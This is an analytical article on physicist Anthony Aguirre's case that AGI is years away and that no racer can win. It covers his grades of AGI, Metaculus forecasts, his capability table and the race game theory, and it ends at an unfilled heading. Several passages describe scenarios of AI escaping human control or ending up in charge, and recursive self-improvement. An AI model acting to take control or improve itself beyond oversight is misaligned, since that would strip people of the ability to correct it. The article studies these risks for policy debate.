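# Anthony Aguirre on AGI timelines and the race among AI companies

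## Who Aguirre is and what he means by AGI

Anthony Aguirre is an American physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does people's intellectual work without their help, is years away rather than decades. He also argues that no company or country can win the race to build AGI, because the winner would not be able to control it, and that people can still stop the race.

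The claims depend on one another. If AGI were fifty years off, there would be little to stop yet. If whoever built it first could keep control of it, a government that feared its rivals would have a decent reason to speed up its own development.

### Career

Aguirre earned his doctorate at Harvard in 2000, with a thesis on dust between galaxies, and spent three years at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He is now the Faggin Presidential Professor for the Physics of Information at the University of California, Santa Cruz. His research covers cosmology, black holes and statistical mechanics. He is not a machine-learning researcher by training, and he bases his case about AI mostly on other people's measurements and his own reasoning from them.

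Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, according to Silicon Flatirons' speaker profile, *Anthony Aguirre*. The institute's November 2025 newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, listed him as executive director and the physicist Max Tegmark as president. The institute's staff page, also titled *Anthony Aguirre*, now lists him as President and CEO, although the biography on that page still calls him executive director.

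In 2015 he also co-founded Metaculus, a forecasting website, with Greg Laughlin. The OECD's undated profile, *Anthony Aguirre*, lists him as Metaculus's president. This connection is slightly relevant because Aguirre cites Metaculus forecasts when he writes about how soon AGI will come. It gives little reason to dismiss the forecasts, since they come from the site's many users rather than from him, and anyone can look up the questions.

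His post at the institute is his larger stake in the issue. The institute gathers signatures for a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and had more than 120,000 by late November 2025. Aguirre argues as a campaigner for a policy even in his main essay, which he presents as his own opinion rather than the institute's official position, though he calls the two compatible.

### The writings

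Aguirre first published the argument in a November 2023 preprint, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. He mostly avoided the term AGI and wrote of "superhuman general-purpose AI" instead. He wanted developers to stop at about the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and to get more out of systems of that size. The preprint already contained the core of his race argument, that rivals who use superhuman AI to compete end up handing control to it.

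In March 2025 he replaced that text with a longer one under a new title, *Keep The Future Human*. Aguirre now uses the usual terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", and he identifies dangerous systems by their properties as well as by the computation that goes into them. He also says much more about what to build instead: capable systems that stay under human control, which he calls "Tool AI". The essay's website lists four policy measures, including legal limits on computation.

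In 2023 Aguirre wanted to stop AI development at the level of the day. He wrote that nobody knew how far AI could advance before the loss of control became unstoppable, and that the real threshold might be the next generation of models or the one after. By March 2025 companies had gone well past the 2023 level without losing control of anything important, and a sceptic could fairly say that the line has moved. A few harmless generations don't refute the 2023 argument, because it called for caution about an unknown threshold and never predicted disaster at the next step. But it also gives no date by which it would be proven wrong.

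Aguirre's later, shorter pieces include "Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity", an article of 18 August 2025 about how quickly safeguards would vanish once AGI was widely available, whether by its developer's choice or through a breach (AI Frontiers, *Anthony Aguirre*). In "Control Inversion", a study published in November 2025, he argues that superintelligence would absorb power from its makers instead of granting it to them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the study "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety" (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*).

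The latest of these works is "A Better Path for AI", from spring 2026. The institute introduced it in the newsletter issue *Pope Leo XIV on AI* as an argument that the race to smarter-than-human AI is "neither inevitable nor desirable". Aguirre discussed it on 11 May 2026 in the institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*. The show notes describe a series of essays on the races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence.

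### Four grades of general AI

People use "AGI" to mean very different things, so a claim that AGI is a few years away means little without the speaker's definition. Aguirre is more careful about this than most. In the March 2025 essay, he sets out a series of levels for general-purpose systems, meaning systems that can do many tasks, including some that nobody trained them for. He gives examples for the levels at which he thought any existed.

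| Grade | What the system can do | Aguirre's examples in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | Performs tasks at the level of an average person, sometimes better | Advanced language models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive | Performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with real but limited autonomy | OpenAI's o3 with added tools and supporting software, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
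| Full AGI | Performs roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or above expert level, and learns efficiently and carries knowledge from one field to another | None |
| Superintelligence | Far surpasses people in every domain, including the combined expertise of many people | None |

Aguirre treats these as points along a continuous range. He especially doubts that there is a sharp border between full AGI and superintelligence. At minimum, he pictures superintelligence as a large number of AGIs that are each well above the best human expert, run at a hundred times human speed, and coordinate very well. By that definition, anyone with full AGI and enough computers already has most of what superintelligence requires.

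No human meets Aguirre's bar for full AGI. A superb surgeon cannot also draft a merger contract, prove theorems and run a shipping company as well as the best people in those fields. Aguirre asks his readers to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know or know of, combined into one person who speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage. One of his examples is a research hospital where a single system reads all the incoming patient data and every new medical paper, designs treatments, manages the clinical trials and draws up the staff rota, and does the same for several other hospitals at once.

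Machines reached breadth first. By early 2025 the best models scored about 90% on MMLU, a test that spans 57 academic subjects, and Aguirre points out that no person could plausibly do as well in all of them. The same models still could not carry out most complicated plans that needed high accuracy. "Human-level" describes them poorly because they had more breadth than any person but were worse than an ordinary office worker at sustained work. In the 2023 text, Aguirre wrote that AI had already reached human level at online tasks, "depending on the humans".

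OpenAI defines AGI differently. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes the company's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Both definitions require autonomy, but OpenAI's is easier to meet in two ways. "Most" is much less than "roughly all", and outperforming humans in general is easier than matching experts. OpenAI's definition is harder to meet in one way, because much valuable work is physical. Aguirre has in mind jobs that people do mainly by computer or telephone, so a system that could not cook, nurse or lay bricks might still be full AGI for him. OpenAI could therefore announce AGI under its charter while Aguirre still saw only an expert-competitive system, and a system could also meet his definition of full AGI but not OpenAI's.

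Aguirre's demanding definition of AGI makes his claim about timing bolder, because full AGI has to arrive later than anything weaker. But it also makes his claim about control easier to defend, because a machine that outdoes the best experts at everything is harder to supervise than a clever assistant.

### The triple intersection

Aguirre also defines AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", and he relies on this definition more when he discusses risk and policy. A system qualifies if it combines high autonomy (it acts independently), high generality (it covers a wide range of tasks) and high intelligence (it is competent at cognitive tasks). He calls this combination the "triple intersection".

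Aguirre's definition of AGI excludes any system that lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence. A driverless car acts by itself and drives well, but it can do nothing except drive, so it lacks generality. GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in 2023 could discuss almost anything with some skill, but it responded only when a person typed something, so it lacked autonomy. AutoGPT, an open-source program from the same year that had GPT-4 repeatedly write its own next instruction, is a fair example of a system that lacked intelligence. Users could give it any goal and leave it to run, but it usually lost track of what it was doing.

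AutoGPT also shows that autonomy takes competence as well as permission to act, because errors multiply over a long job. Aguirre calculates that an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a twenty-step job only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). He thinks the assistants of early 2025 stayed tool-like partly because their makers wanted them that way, but largely because they were not competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions.

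He breaks the properties down further, into the skills that AI still needed at that time.

- Intelligence needed a firmer hold on the truth, better learning and memory, more abstraction, and a working model of the world.
- Autonomy needed planning, the pursuit of goals, originality, and some awareness of itself.
- Generality needed flexible problem-solving, the ability to handle sight and sound together, and the ability to act in a physical environment.

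The physical skill is an odd fit for a definition of AGI that covers only intellectual tasks. A system could be in the triple intersection without being sentient, that is, without being able to feel.

Aguirre thinks a system outside the intersection can still be dangerous. In *Keep The Future Human*, he contrasts a pet tiger with a chainsaw, which can do terrible harm but has no plans of its own. Systems with two of the properties carry more risk than systems with one, and he wants great care taken with any system that comes close to having all of them.

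The two definitions are not quite consistent. Aguirre writes that the triple intersection is currently unique to humans, so an ordinary capable person is in it, but no person meets the standard for full AGI. An AI system with the independence, range and competence of one good all-round employee would therefore be in the triple intersection and still fall well short of full AGI. The meaning of "high" also shifts. When Aguirre lists what developers could go on building, he includes general systems "at human but not superhuman level", which suggests that high intelligence in this context begins somewhere above the human level.

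This difference affects the predicted date, because an all-round artificial employee could arrive well before a machine that equals the best experts in nearly every field. "Roughly all" is also open to dispute, since a doubter can always find one more task that the machine fails. The fairest reading is that Aguirre is predicting the arrival of full AGI, as the table describes it, and uses the triple intersection to identify which systems are dangerous on the way there.

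### Scaling laws, FLOP and Metaculus

Much of the argument about timing depends on computation, which is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers by a computer. Researchers count the FLOP used to train a model and give a machine's speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 of them. Ten thousand such chips would need a little over a day if none sat idle. Narrow systems can take far less computation to train. Aguirre puts the figure for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, at one hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He proposes legal limits on AI measured in FLOP and FLOP/s.

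A scaling law is a measured regularity that links the computation used in training to how well the model performs. For language models, performance here usually means the model's error when it predicts the next piece of a text. In its simplest form the law is

error ≈ a × C^(−b)

where C is the training computation and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With b at 0.05, for example, ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 11% again. Companies can therefore estimate what a larger model will achieve on this measure before they pay for it, which goes some way to explain why investors have put so much money into computing power. The law concerns prediction error only. It does not tell anyone at what point a model will be able to plan a month's work or run a company, and a forecast of AGI needs some further argument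 to get from the one to the other.

Metaculus tries to answer such questions by combining many people's forecasts. Each question has written criteria that determine how it will resolve. Users enter a probability or a range of dates, which they can revise at any time. The site combines their entries into one community forecast and scores the users once the answer is known. Aguirre has cited its forecasts for both a "weak" and a "strong" form of general AI. Users are predicting when a question's criteria will be met, so their forecast applies to full AGI only to the extent that those criteria match Aguirre's definition.

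## Why he expects AGI within years

Aguirre recalled on the podcast AXRP (2025) that when he and others started the Future of Life Institute, AGI seemed "clearly decades away, if not centuries in some people's opinion". Ten years later he was calling it imminent. The notes for the institute's podcast episode *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025) are slightly less definite, describing the companies as likely to succeed in building AGI "soon, possibly within years". His 2026 series, "A Better Path for AI", is mostly about which kinds of AI to build, and the institute's notes for the podcast about it contain no date for AGI.

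Aguirre, in the *Executive summary* of his March 2025 essay, lists five pieces of evidence for short timelines:

- Scaling laws connect computation to capability, and companies are on course to use orders of magnitude more computation within several years.
- The heads of AI companies believe, in public and in private, that they can reach some form of AGI within a few years, and some of them have already seen the next generation of models.
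- Forecasters with good track records give AGI, by some definition, a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five.
- Companies are putting their resources into agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and have nicknamed 2025 the "year of the agent".
- AI contributes more and more to its own improvement.

### Computation, company leaders and agents

Aguirre thinks it "almost certain" that larger models will be able to do new things, though he grants in *Keep the Future Human* that more computation improves general abilities less predictably than it improves clearly defined scores. He doesn't claim that scaling laws give a date for AGI.

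By early 2025 companies had also found a second way to use computation, by letting a finished model work longer on each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, human experts average about 70%. GPT-4o scored 56%, while o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, scored 78% and 88%. This reasoning took a lot of computation. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract problem-solving. A competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. To match that speed, o3 would have needed about 10^20 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times what he thinks a model like GPT-4 needs to process text as fast as people do. A forecast that relies on this kind of reasoning therefore also depends on costs falling a long way.

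The beliefs of company leaders are weaker evidence. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that these people are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines because they need investors, and compared them with the heads of cryptocurrency and tobacco companies. Aguirre's point about private beliefs partly answers this, since a sales pitch would not explain what executives think in private. But outsiders can't check those beliefs, and sincere experts get dates wrong too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, wrongly expected AI to replace radiologists within about five years.

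Aguirre's argument about agents starts from their trouble with long jobs, over which errors multiply. This problem could shrink quickly, because a model that seems only slightly better at each step can take on much longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of about 23 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is nearly 700. The calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the job, so it underestimates agents that can notice and fix their errors.

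### The Metaculus forecasts, then and now

Aguirre's figures, counted from March 2025, amount to a 25% chance of AGI by a date between March 2026 and March 2027, and a 50% chance by a date between March 2027 and March 2030. He gives ranges because he is combining two Metaculus questions. The earlier date in each range is presumably for "weak" AGI and the later one for "full" AGI.

In January 2020, a user listed on the site only as Anthony posted the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* To qualify, one unified system must be able to pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person), resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

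The full question has harder criteria, which the forecasting site Manifold reproduces in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* They include passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to unmask the machine, showing high competence in many fields, and being able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robot arms.

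These tests don't closely match Aguirre's definition of full AGI, which covers only intellectual work. The model car test could delay the question's resolution for reasons unrelated to that definition. But the other tests are short, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to run a project for a month. Some users probably ignore the detailed criteria and forecast their own idea of AGI.

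| When users made the forecast | Median for weak AGI | Median for full AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About March 2027 | About March 2030 | Aguirre, converted to dates |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
| Earlier in 2026 (March for full AGI) | 23 June 2028 | September 2032 | Metaculus; a copy kept by Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 or later | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

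Neither question had resolved by the date of the last row, so Aguirre's earliest date, March 2026, passed without weak AGI. This is only weak evidence against his forecast, because an event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen.

Since March 2025, the median forecast for weak AGI has moved about six months later, and the median for full AGI about eight. More time than that has passed, so forecasters now expect a shorter wait than they did when he wrote. But the median for full AGI moved from about 2030 to 2033 and most of the way back in under two years, so it is only a rough estimate.

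The forecasters have also been too early before. When someone on Manifold opened the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was 18 October 2025. The forecasts don't fit together very well, either. The forecasters put the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI, or about January 2030, which is ten months before their median for full AGI. Medians don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, but there is still reason to be wary of relying on any one of these dates.

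Aguirre also writes that the vast majority of experts find the idea of AGI being decades away "simply no longer tenable." The forecasters he prefers were less sure. In October 2025, the site's range for full AGI ran from October 2028 to June 2045. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, as seems likely, users saw a one-in-four chance that full AGI was at least about twenty years away. By the latest forecast, the end of the range had moved earlier, to October 2036.

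### The table of missing capabilities

In *At the threshold*, the essay's fifth chapter, Aguirre presents his most original evidence, a table of fifteen human capabilities that AI still lacked. For each one, he gives percentage estimates of whether AI will reach human level by scaling up current methods, by adding techniques researchers already know, or by developing new ones. He based the table on systems from mid-2024 and later adjusted some of the estimates.

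| Capability | Scaling | Known techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Planning | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Truth-grounding (not making things up) | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Flexible problem-solving | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Learning and memory | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Abstraction and recursion | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| World models | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Agency | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Self-direction | 40 | 45 | 15 |
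| Self-reference | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Self-awareness | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Embodied intelligence | 5 | 85 | 10 |
| Multi-sense processing | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Originality | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Sentience | 5 | 10 | 85 |

Aguirre thinks larger models alone will probably not be enough for planning, but he gives an 85% chance that known methods will be, such as better training and software that organises the model's work. He is less confident about world models, the constantly updated picture of their surroundings that people use to predict what will happen next, and sees a 30% chance that researchers will need new methods for them.

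The reasoning row adds up to 105, which must be a slip. This makes no practical difference, because the chance of needing a new technique stays at about 5% however one corrects the total.

The table covers how AI might reach human level and gives no dates. An 85% chance that known techniques will solve planning is consistent with either two or twenty years of engineering. The table also has no column for the possibility that AI never reaches human level at some capability, so its percentages are based on the assumption that it eventually will.

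Aguirre concludes that it is "fairly clear" that AI is on track for broadly above-human intelligence through scaling and known techniques. His numbers support something weaker. The following calculation is not his. Leave out sentience, which his definition of AGI doesn't require, and ask how likely it is that none of the other capabilities needs a new technique. If the rows are independent, the answer is the product of each row's chance of not needing one. Every row except learning and memory gives

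0.95⁴ × 0.90⁴ × 0.85² × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 0.16

and learning and memory, at 0.85, brings this down to about 14%. Suppose instead that the rows are as closely linked as they can be, so that whenever any capability needs a new technique, world models do too. Then only the hardest row matters, and the answer is 70%. So on Aguirre's own estimates, the chance that AI needs no new technique is somewhere between 14% and 70%.

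He has a good reply to the low figure. He notes beside the table that the capabilities are not independent, since progress in one usually comes with progress in others, and that an AI system could advance AI research without having all of them. If such a system needs only reasoning, planning, truth-grounding, flexible problem-solving, learning and memory, abstraction, agency and originality, the range becomes 45% to 80%. It is debatable which capabilities AI research needs, and adding world models to the list lowers the range to between 31% and 70%.

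A new technique need not take long to find, either. Most of Aguirre's table still describes mid-2024, but by March 2025 he regarded reasoning as "essentially solved". He also puts the scale of the effort at several times the cost of the Apollo programme and writes that "We should not bet on failure." The argument from scale is stronger for capabilities that need known techniques than for those that need new ideas, because funding leads to engineering progress more reliably than to discoveries.

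Other writers have gone through similar lists and disagree about what is missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names planning, continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training) and reliability among six problems that need fundamental research, and denies that language models have made any progress on them. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* scores models against well-educated humans and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. It identifies visual processing and continual learning as the largest remaining problems and says both look solvable. Aguirre is much closer to the second view. He gives an 80% chance that known techniques will solve learning and memory. As of March 2025, developers had not yet built continual learning into large general models.

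### How AI speeds up its own development

Aguirre describes AI progress as a cycle with several stages, most of them faster than the one before. In the slowest stage, which takes years, success attracts investment that pays for better hardware. Developing a new model takes one to two years, and in March 2025 people still led that work with help from AI. AI systems can produce training data for other systems within months, if someone can check its quality. They can build their own software tools in days or weeks, and he knew of early experiments with this.

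The last two stages were speculative. Groups of AI systems might work out better ways to organise themselves in hours to weeks. The final stage is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Aguirre listed this as "not yet possible" and gave no timescale.

He expects a runaway in capability once AI matches human researchers at AI research, and adds that it had "arguably" already begun. A runaway requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. If AI doubles the speed of research and then helps no further, five years of remaining work still takes two and a half. Any stage that still depends on factories, long training runs or human judgement can also hold up the rest.

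In Aguirre's account, people still led the development of new models in March 2025, which gives little support to the idea that a runaway had already begun. Whether AI can take over that work depends partly on how well its progress on one kind of task carries over to others.

Some of Aguirre's most striking evidence is a report that o3 solved 25% of a set of math problems that even excellent mathematicians would need a long time to solve, if they could solve them at all. But a computer can often check a mathematical answer, which gives a model a clear signal to learn from, whereas someone has to judge whether a research report has found the important point. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), some people had hoped that training on easily checked problems would also make models good at everything else, but it mostly didn't. Anthropic's coding agents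 got better at working independently because the company trained them for it. Aguirre's table allows for this, since it counts training for a particular skill as a known technique. But progress is slower this way than if each gain in reasoning had also improved the other skills.

### The case for longer timelines

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, makes a more careful case for longer timelines than people who think language models are a dead end. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July, Ord argued that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion in capability. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that his essay "Broad Timelines" gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

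Ord's range does not rule out Aguirre's dates, but it puts much more weight on the later ones. Gains in reasoning have not spread to other skills, which fits this view. If each kind of judgement needs its own training, and nobody has an easy way to score good judgement, the last few capabilities could take longer to develop than all the earlier ones, which would delay full AGI.

Developers have already filled several large gaps, which is one reason to think Ord's range stretches too far. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale that AI Frontiers used, mainly because it could handle images and audio, take in much more text at once and do better mathematics. None of this required AI to improve itself without human help. But this progress is weaker evidence about judgement in open-ended work, which is harder to train for.

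Companies probably can't keep increasing their computing budgets and research staff at recent rates much beyond about 2030. If AI can do most AI research by then, progress could continue without the extra money and people. If it can't, a more slowly growing field will have to solve the remaining problems, and full AGI could be a long way off even though the forecasters' median estimate is November 2030.

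## What drives the race and why he says nobody can win it

Companies are spending on AI as though AGI were close, even though forecasts suggest it could still be far off. Aguirre says this is because companies and governments both expect a huge prize for building it first. He thinks they are mistaken, because the winner won't be able to keep the prize.

### What companies and governments want

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that AI companies want AGI in particular because it can replace workers one for one. The companies talk openly about raising productivity and making profits, but an excellent assistant could also do both, and it would have the same very large market because they could sell it in every industry at once. Other AI can help workers and even displace some of them, but he says only AGI can take over a thinking job completely. The world economy produces about $100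 trillion a year, and a substantial part of that goes to workers' pay, so taking over even a fraction of their work would be worth trillions. He adds that the companies believe an employer will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker, but customers won't pay that much for a productivity tool.

Aguirre writes that companies avoid this subject in public and discuss it freely in private. Some evidence is public, though. The startup investor Y Combinator has asked founders for AI agents that "automate the work entirely". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. That is far more than the world spends on software, so it must include a lot of work that people are now paid to do. But companies choose such figures to impress investors, so this one is better evidence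 of ambition than of likely sales.

Governments talk about economic and scientific leadership, but Aguirre believes that military and intelligence leaders are more interested in getting AGI before anyone else. In his account, they fear that the first country to have it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Outsiders can't check his account of private meetings, but a US congressional commission on China did recommend a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Aguirre found surprisingly little justification for the recommendation in the commission's report.

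He also accuses companies of using the rivalry with China to avoid regulation. His example is Meta, which argued both that America must secure its technological lead and that Meta should release its most powerful models openly. Releasing them openly would also give them to America's rivals.

People who want superintelligence hope for cures, longer lives and new energy sources. Aguirre agrees that these would be good but asks whether having them sooner is worth the risk. He is more suspicious of superhuman "advice", since people who can't follow the reasoning of a far more capable system would be taking orders from it. After listing nine hopes, he adds a tenth, power. Each company or country believes that intelligence brings power and that it would be the best one to hold that power.

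Aguirre's 2026 series "A Better Path for AI" describes races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, which he thinks can concentrate power and weaken people's control over their own lives. Social media companies compete for attention because they earn more the longer people keep looking. "Attachment" presumably refers to chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Neither of these two races depends on AGI, so both would be a problem even if AGI were decades away. The launch text, which Donline (2026) reposted, proposes rules on responsibility that would give companies a market reason to prefer controllable tools to autonomous agents. This fits Aguirre's view that the race comes from incentives, which governments can change.

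### How competition lowers safety

Aguirre accepts that competition often brings lower prices, new ideas and rivals who watch each other. But AGI safety work takes time, and a company that delays to do it bears the full loss from the delay, while everyone shares the harm if the system goes wrong.

This could make even frightened companies race, as an example with invented numbers (not Aguirre's) shows. Suppose two equally good companies each choose to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one is fast, it finishes first 90% of the time. A fast winner causes a catastrophe 20% of the time and a careful winner 4%. A company gains 1 if it finishes first safely and nothing if its rival does. If there is a catastrophe, both lose the same amount. The table gives a company's average result.

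| This company | Its rival | If a catastrophe costs 1 | If a catastrophe costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Fast | Careful | 0.54 | −0.20 |
| Careful | Fast | −0.09 | −0.82 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.20 | −0.60 |

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, each company does better by being fast whatever its rival does, so both end up with 0.20 when they could have had 0.44 by being careful. If it counts as a loss of 5, each company does best by doing what its rival does. Two companies that both dread a catastrophe could therefore still race because neither trusts the other to be careful, but they would also have good reason to keep an agreement once they had one. This is why Aguirre cares so much whether the racers believe they would all lose.

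Anthropic's change of safety policy in February 2026 is an example of the pressure he describes. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors continued, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Anthropic denied that it was giving in to market pressure and promised to be transparent and to match its rivals' safety efforts. Kaplan may well be right that stopping alone wouldn't help, but if every company reasons this way, none of them stops. A promise to match rivals also offers little protection when the rivals are cutting back too.

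Executives have also denied that safety and capability conflict. They argue that more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, and they hope future models will work out how to make their successors safe. Fortune (2026), reporting these views in September, pointed out that a more powerful model can do more damage when it goes wrong. Aguirre had objected in 2025 that using AI to make the next AI safe arguably assumes what it is supposed to achieve, since the first AI has to be trustworthy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks powerful AI is necessary for this work, but he too called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky.

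### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic published a post about AI that builds its own successors. The Future of Life Institute responded with a fairly friendly headline in which the company "considers a pause" (*Statement*, 2026). By November the institute was openly hostile. On 18 November it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which promoted a statement calling on people to curb Anthropic's political influence and "reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, several Nobel laureates, Tegmark and Aguirre.

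Aguirre said Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and push for laws that force its competitors to stop too. Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement was their "competitive advantage". The institute also cited Anthropic's disclosure in its share-offering documents that its model Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, and an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI development at the company had nearly doubled in speed. It quoted the documents' warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic had already said in its amended filing of 10 November that it had met this definition, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

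Anthropic's position is closer to Aguirre's than the statement suggests. In its June post, reprinted in part in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026), the company wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but could arrive before most institutions are ready, and that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI work. The campaign group ControlAI objected, in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, that wanting the option to pause is different from wanting a pause. Anthropic did want AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic and Aguirre disagree mainly about what a company should do until its competitors agree to slow down. Anthropic carries on while arguing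 for joint restraint, whereas Aguirre wants it to stop now.

The institute's best evidence comes from Anthropic's own filings. It is less fair in how it quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. The institute left out what Hubinger said next, his view of Anthropic, which is included in the longer quotation in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. It is hard to know whether Anthropic is the worst offender, as Tegmark claims, because much of the evidence against it exists only because Anthropic published it or gave METR access to internal data. A more secretive company could be doing the same things.

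### The four outcomes

Aguirre supports his claim that nobody can win with a short argument from game theory. He asks readers to imagine that a company, perhaps with a government's help, is clearly about to develop AI that rapidly improves itself. He thinks the race can then end in only four ways:

1. The racers agree to stop, or someone forces them to.
2. One of them develops AGI and stops the others.
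3. They destroy each other's capacity to continue.
4. Several of them carry on and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He wants the racers to stop, but each of them can say that the others would rush ahead.

If one country built AGI, others would soon build their own, so the first country would have to stop them to win. Aguirre argues that military force means war and that cyberattacks would escalate into war. He calls it "magical thinking" to suppose that an AI could persuade other countries to give up, and he is just as dismissive of buying them out.

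If the United States seemed close to such a system, China would expect to lose power, and the US government would expect the same if China seemed close. Either would have strong reasons to steal the system or, failing that, to destroy it. They might begin by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip production. Aguirre argues that an attempt to win would lead to mutual destruction, because the attacks would end only once everyone had lost the ability to continue the race or the ability to attack, which would probably take a catastrophic war.

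If several countries kept going instead, they would have too little time for the careful work needed to control AI, and AI would end up in charge. If they somehow did keep control, hostile powers would each command an extremely capable system, and Aguirre expects war even then. So his argument about attack doesn't depend on AGI being uncontrollable, because rivals also have reason to fear an AGI that its owner controls.

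The step from fear to war is the weakest part of this argument. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union responded by spying and building its own bomb, and the United States did not go to war to keep its monopoly. Since then, several countries hostile to one another have had nuclear weapons for decades without a nuclear war. AGI could be more frightening, because a government might believe it would lose everything at once. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that sufficiently strong AI could presumably upend nuclear deterrence, which would give a rival a reason to act early. But attacking a nuclear-armed country would be close to suicidal, so a government would need to be very sure of the danger.

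The paper Mowshowitz was discussing, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how the race could stall without a treaty or a war. Each country would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. That could go badly wrong if someone misread a rival's progress, but Aguirre's list doesn't obviously include a lasting stand-off.

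Aguirre's four outcomes also don't cover every way today's race could end, because they leave out a plateau. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligence at all. The omission isn't a mistake in Aguirre's reasoning, since his scenario starts with a company on the verge of rapid self-improvement.

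A more serious omission is the possibility that a lead brings only gradual benefits. In "Most Technologies Aren't Races" (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that nobody came to rule the world by winning a race for electricity, cars or computers. Other countries caught up, and being a few years behind mattered little. He made an exception for AI that improves itself so fast that a short lead becomes overwhelming. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) starts from that exception, and in it Alexander recommends a plan for joint regulation with China. Aguirre's argument also depends on fast recursive self-improvement, which Ord and others doubt.

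Aguirre's partial answer is that false beliefs can be dangerous too. He writes that AGI would threaten the world's power structures if it were game-changing "or even believed to be so". A government might attack a rival because it wrongly believes the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage.

### Why the winner would lose control

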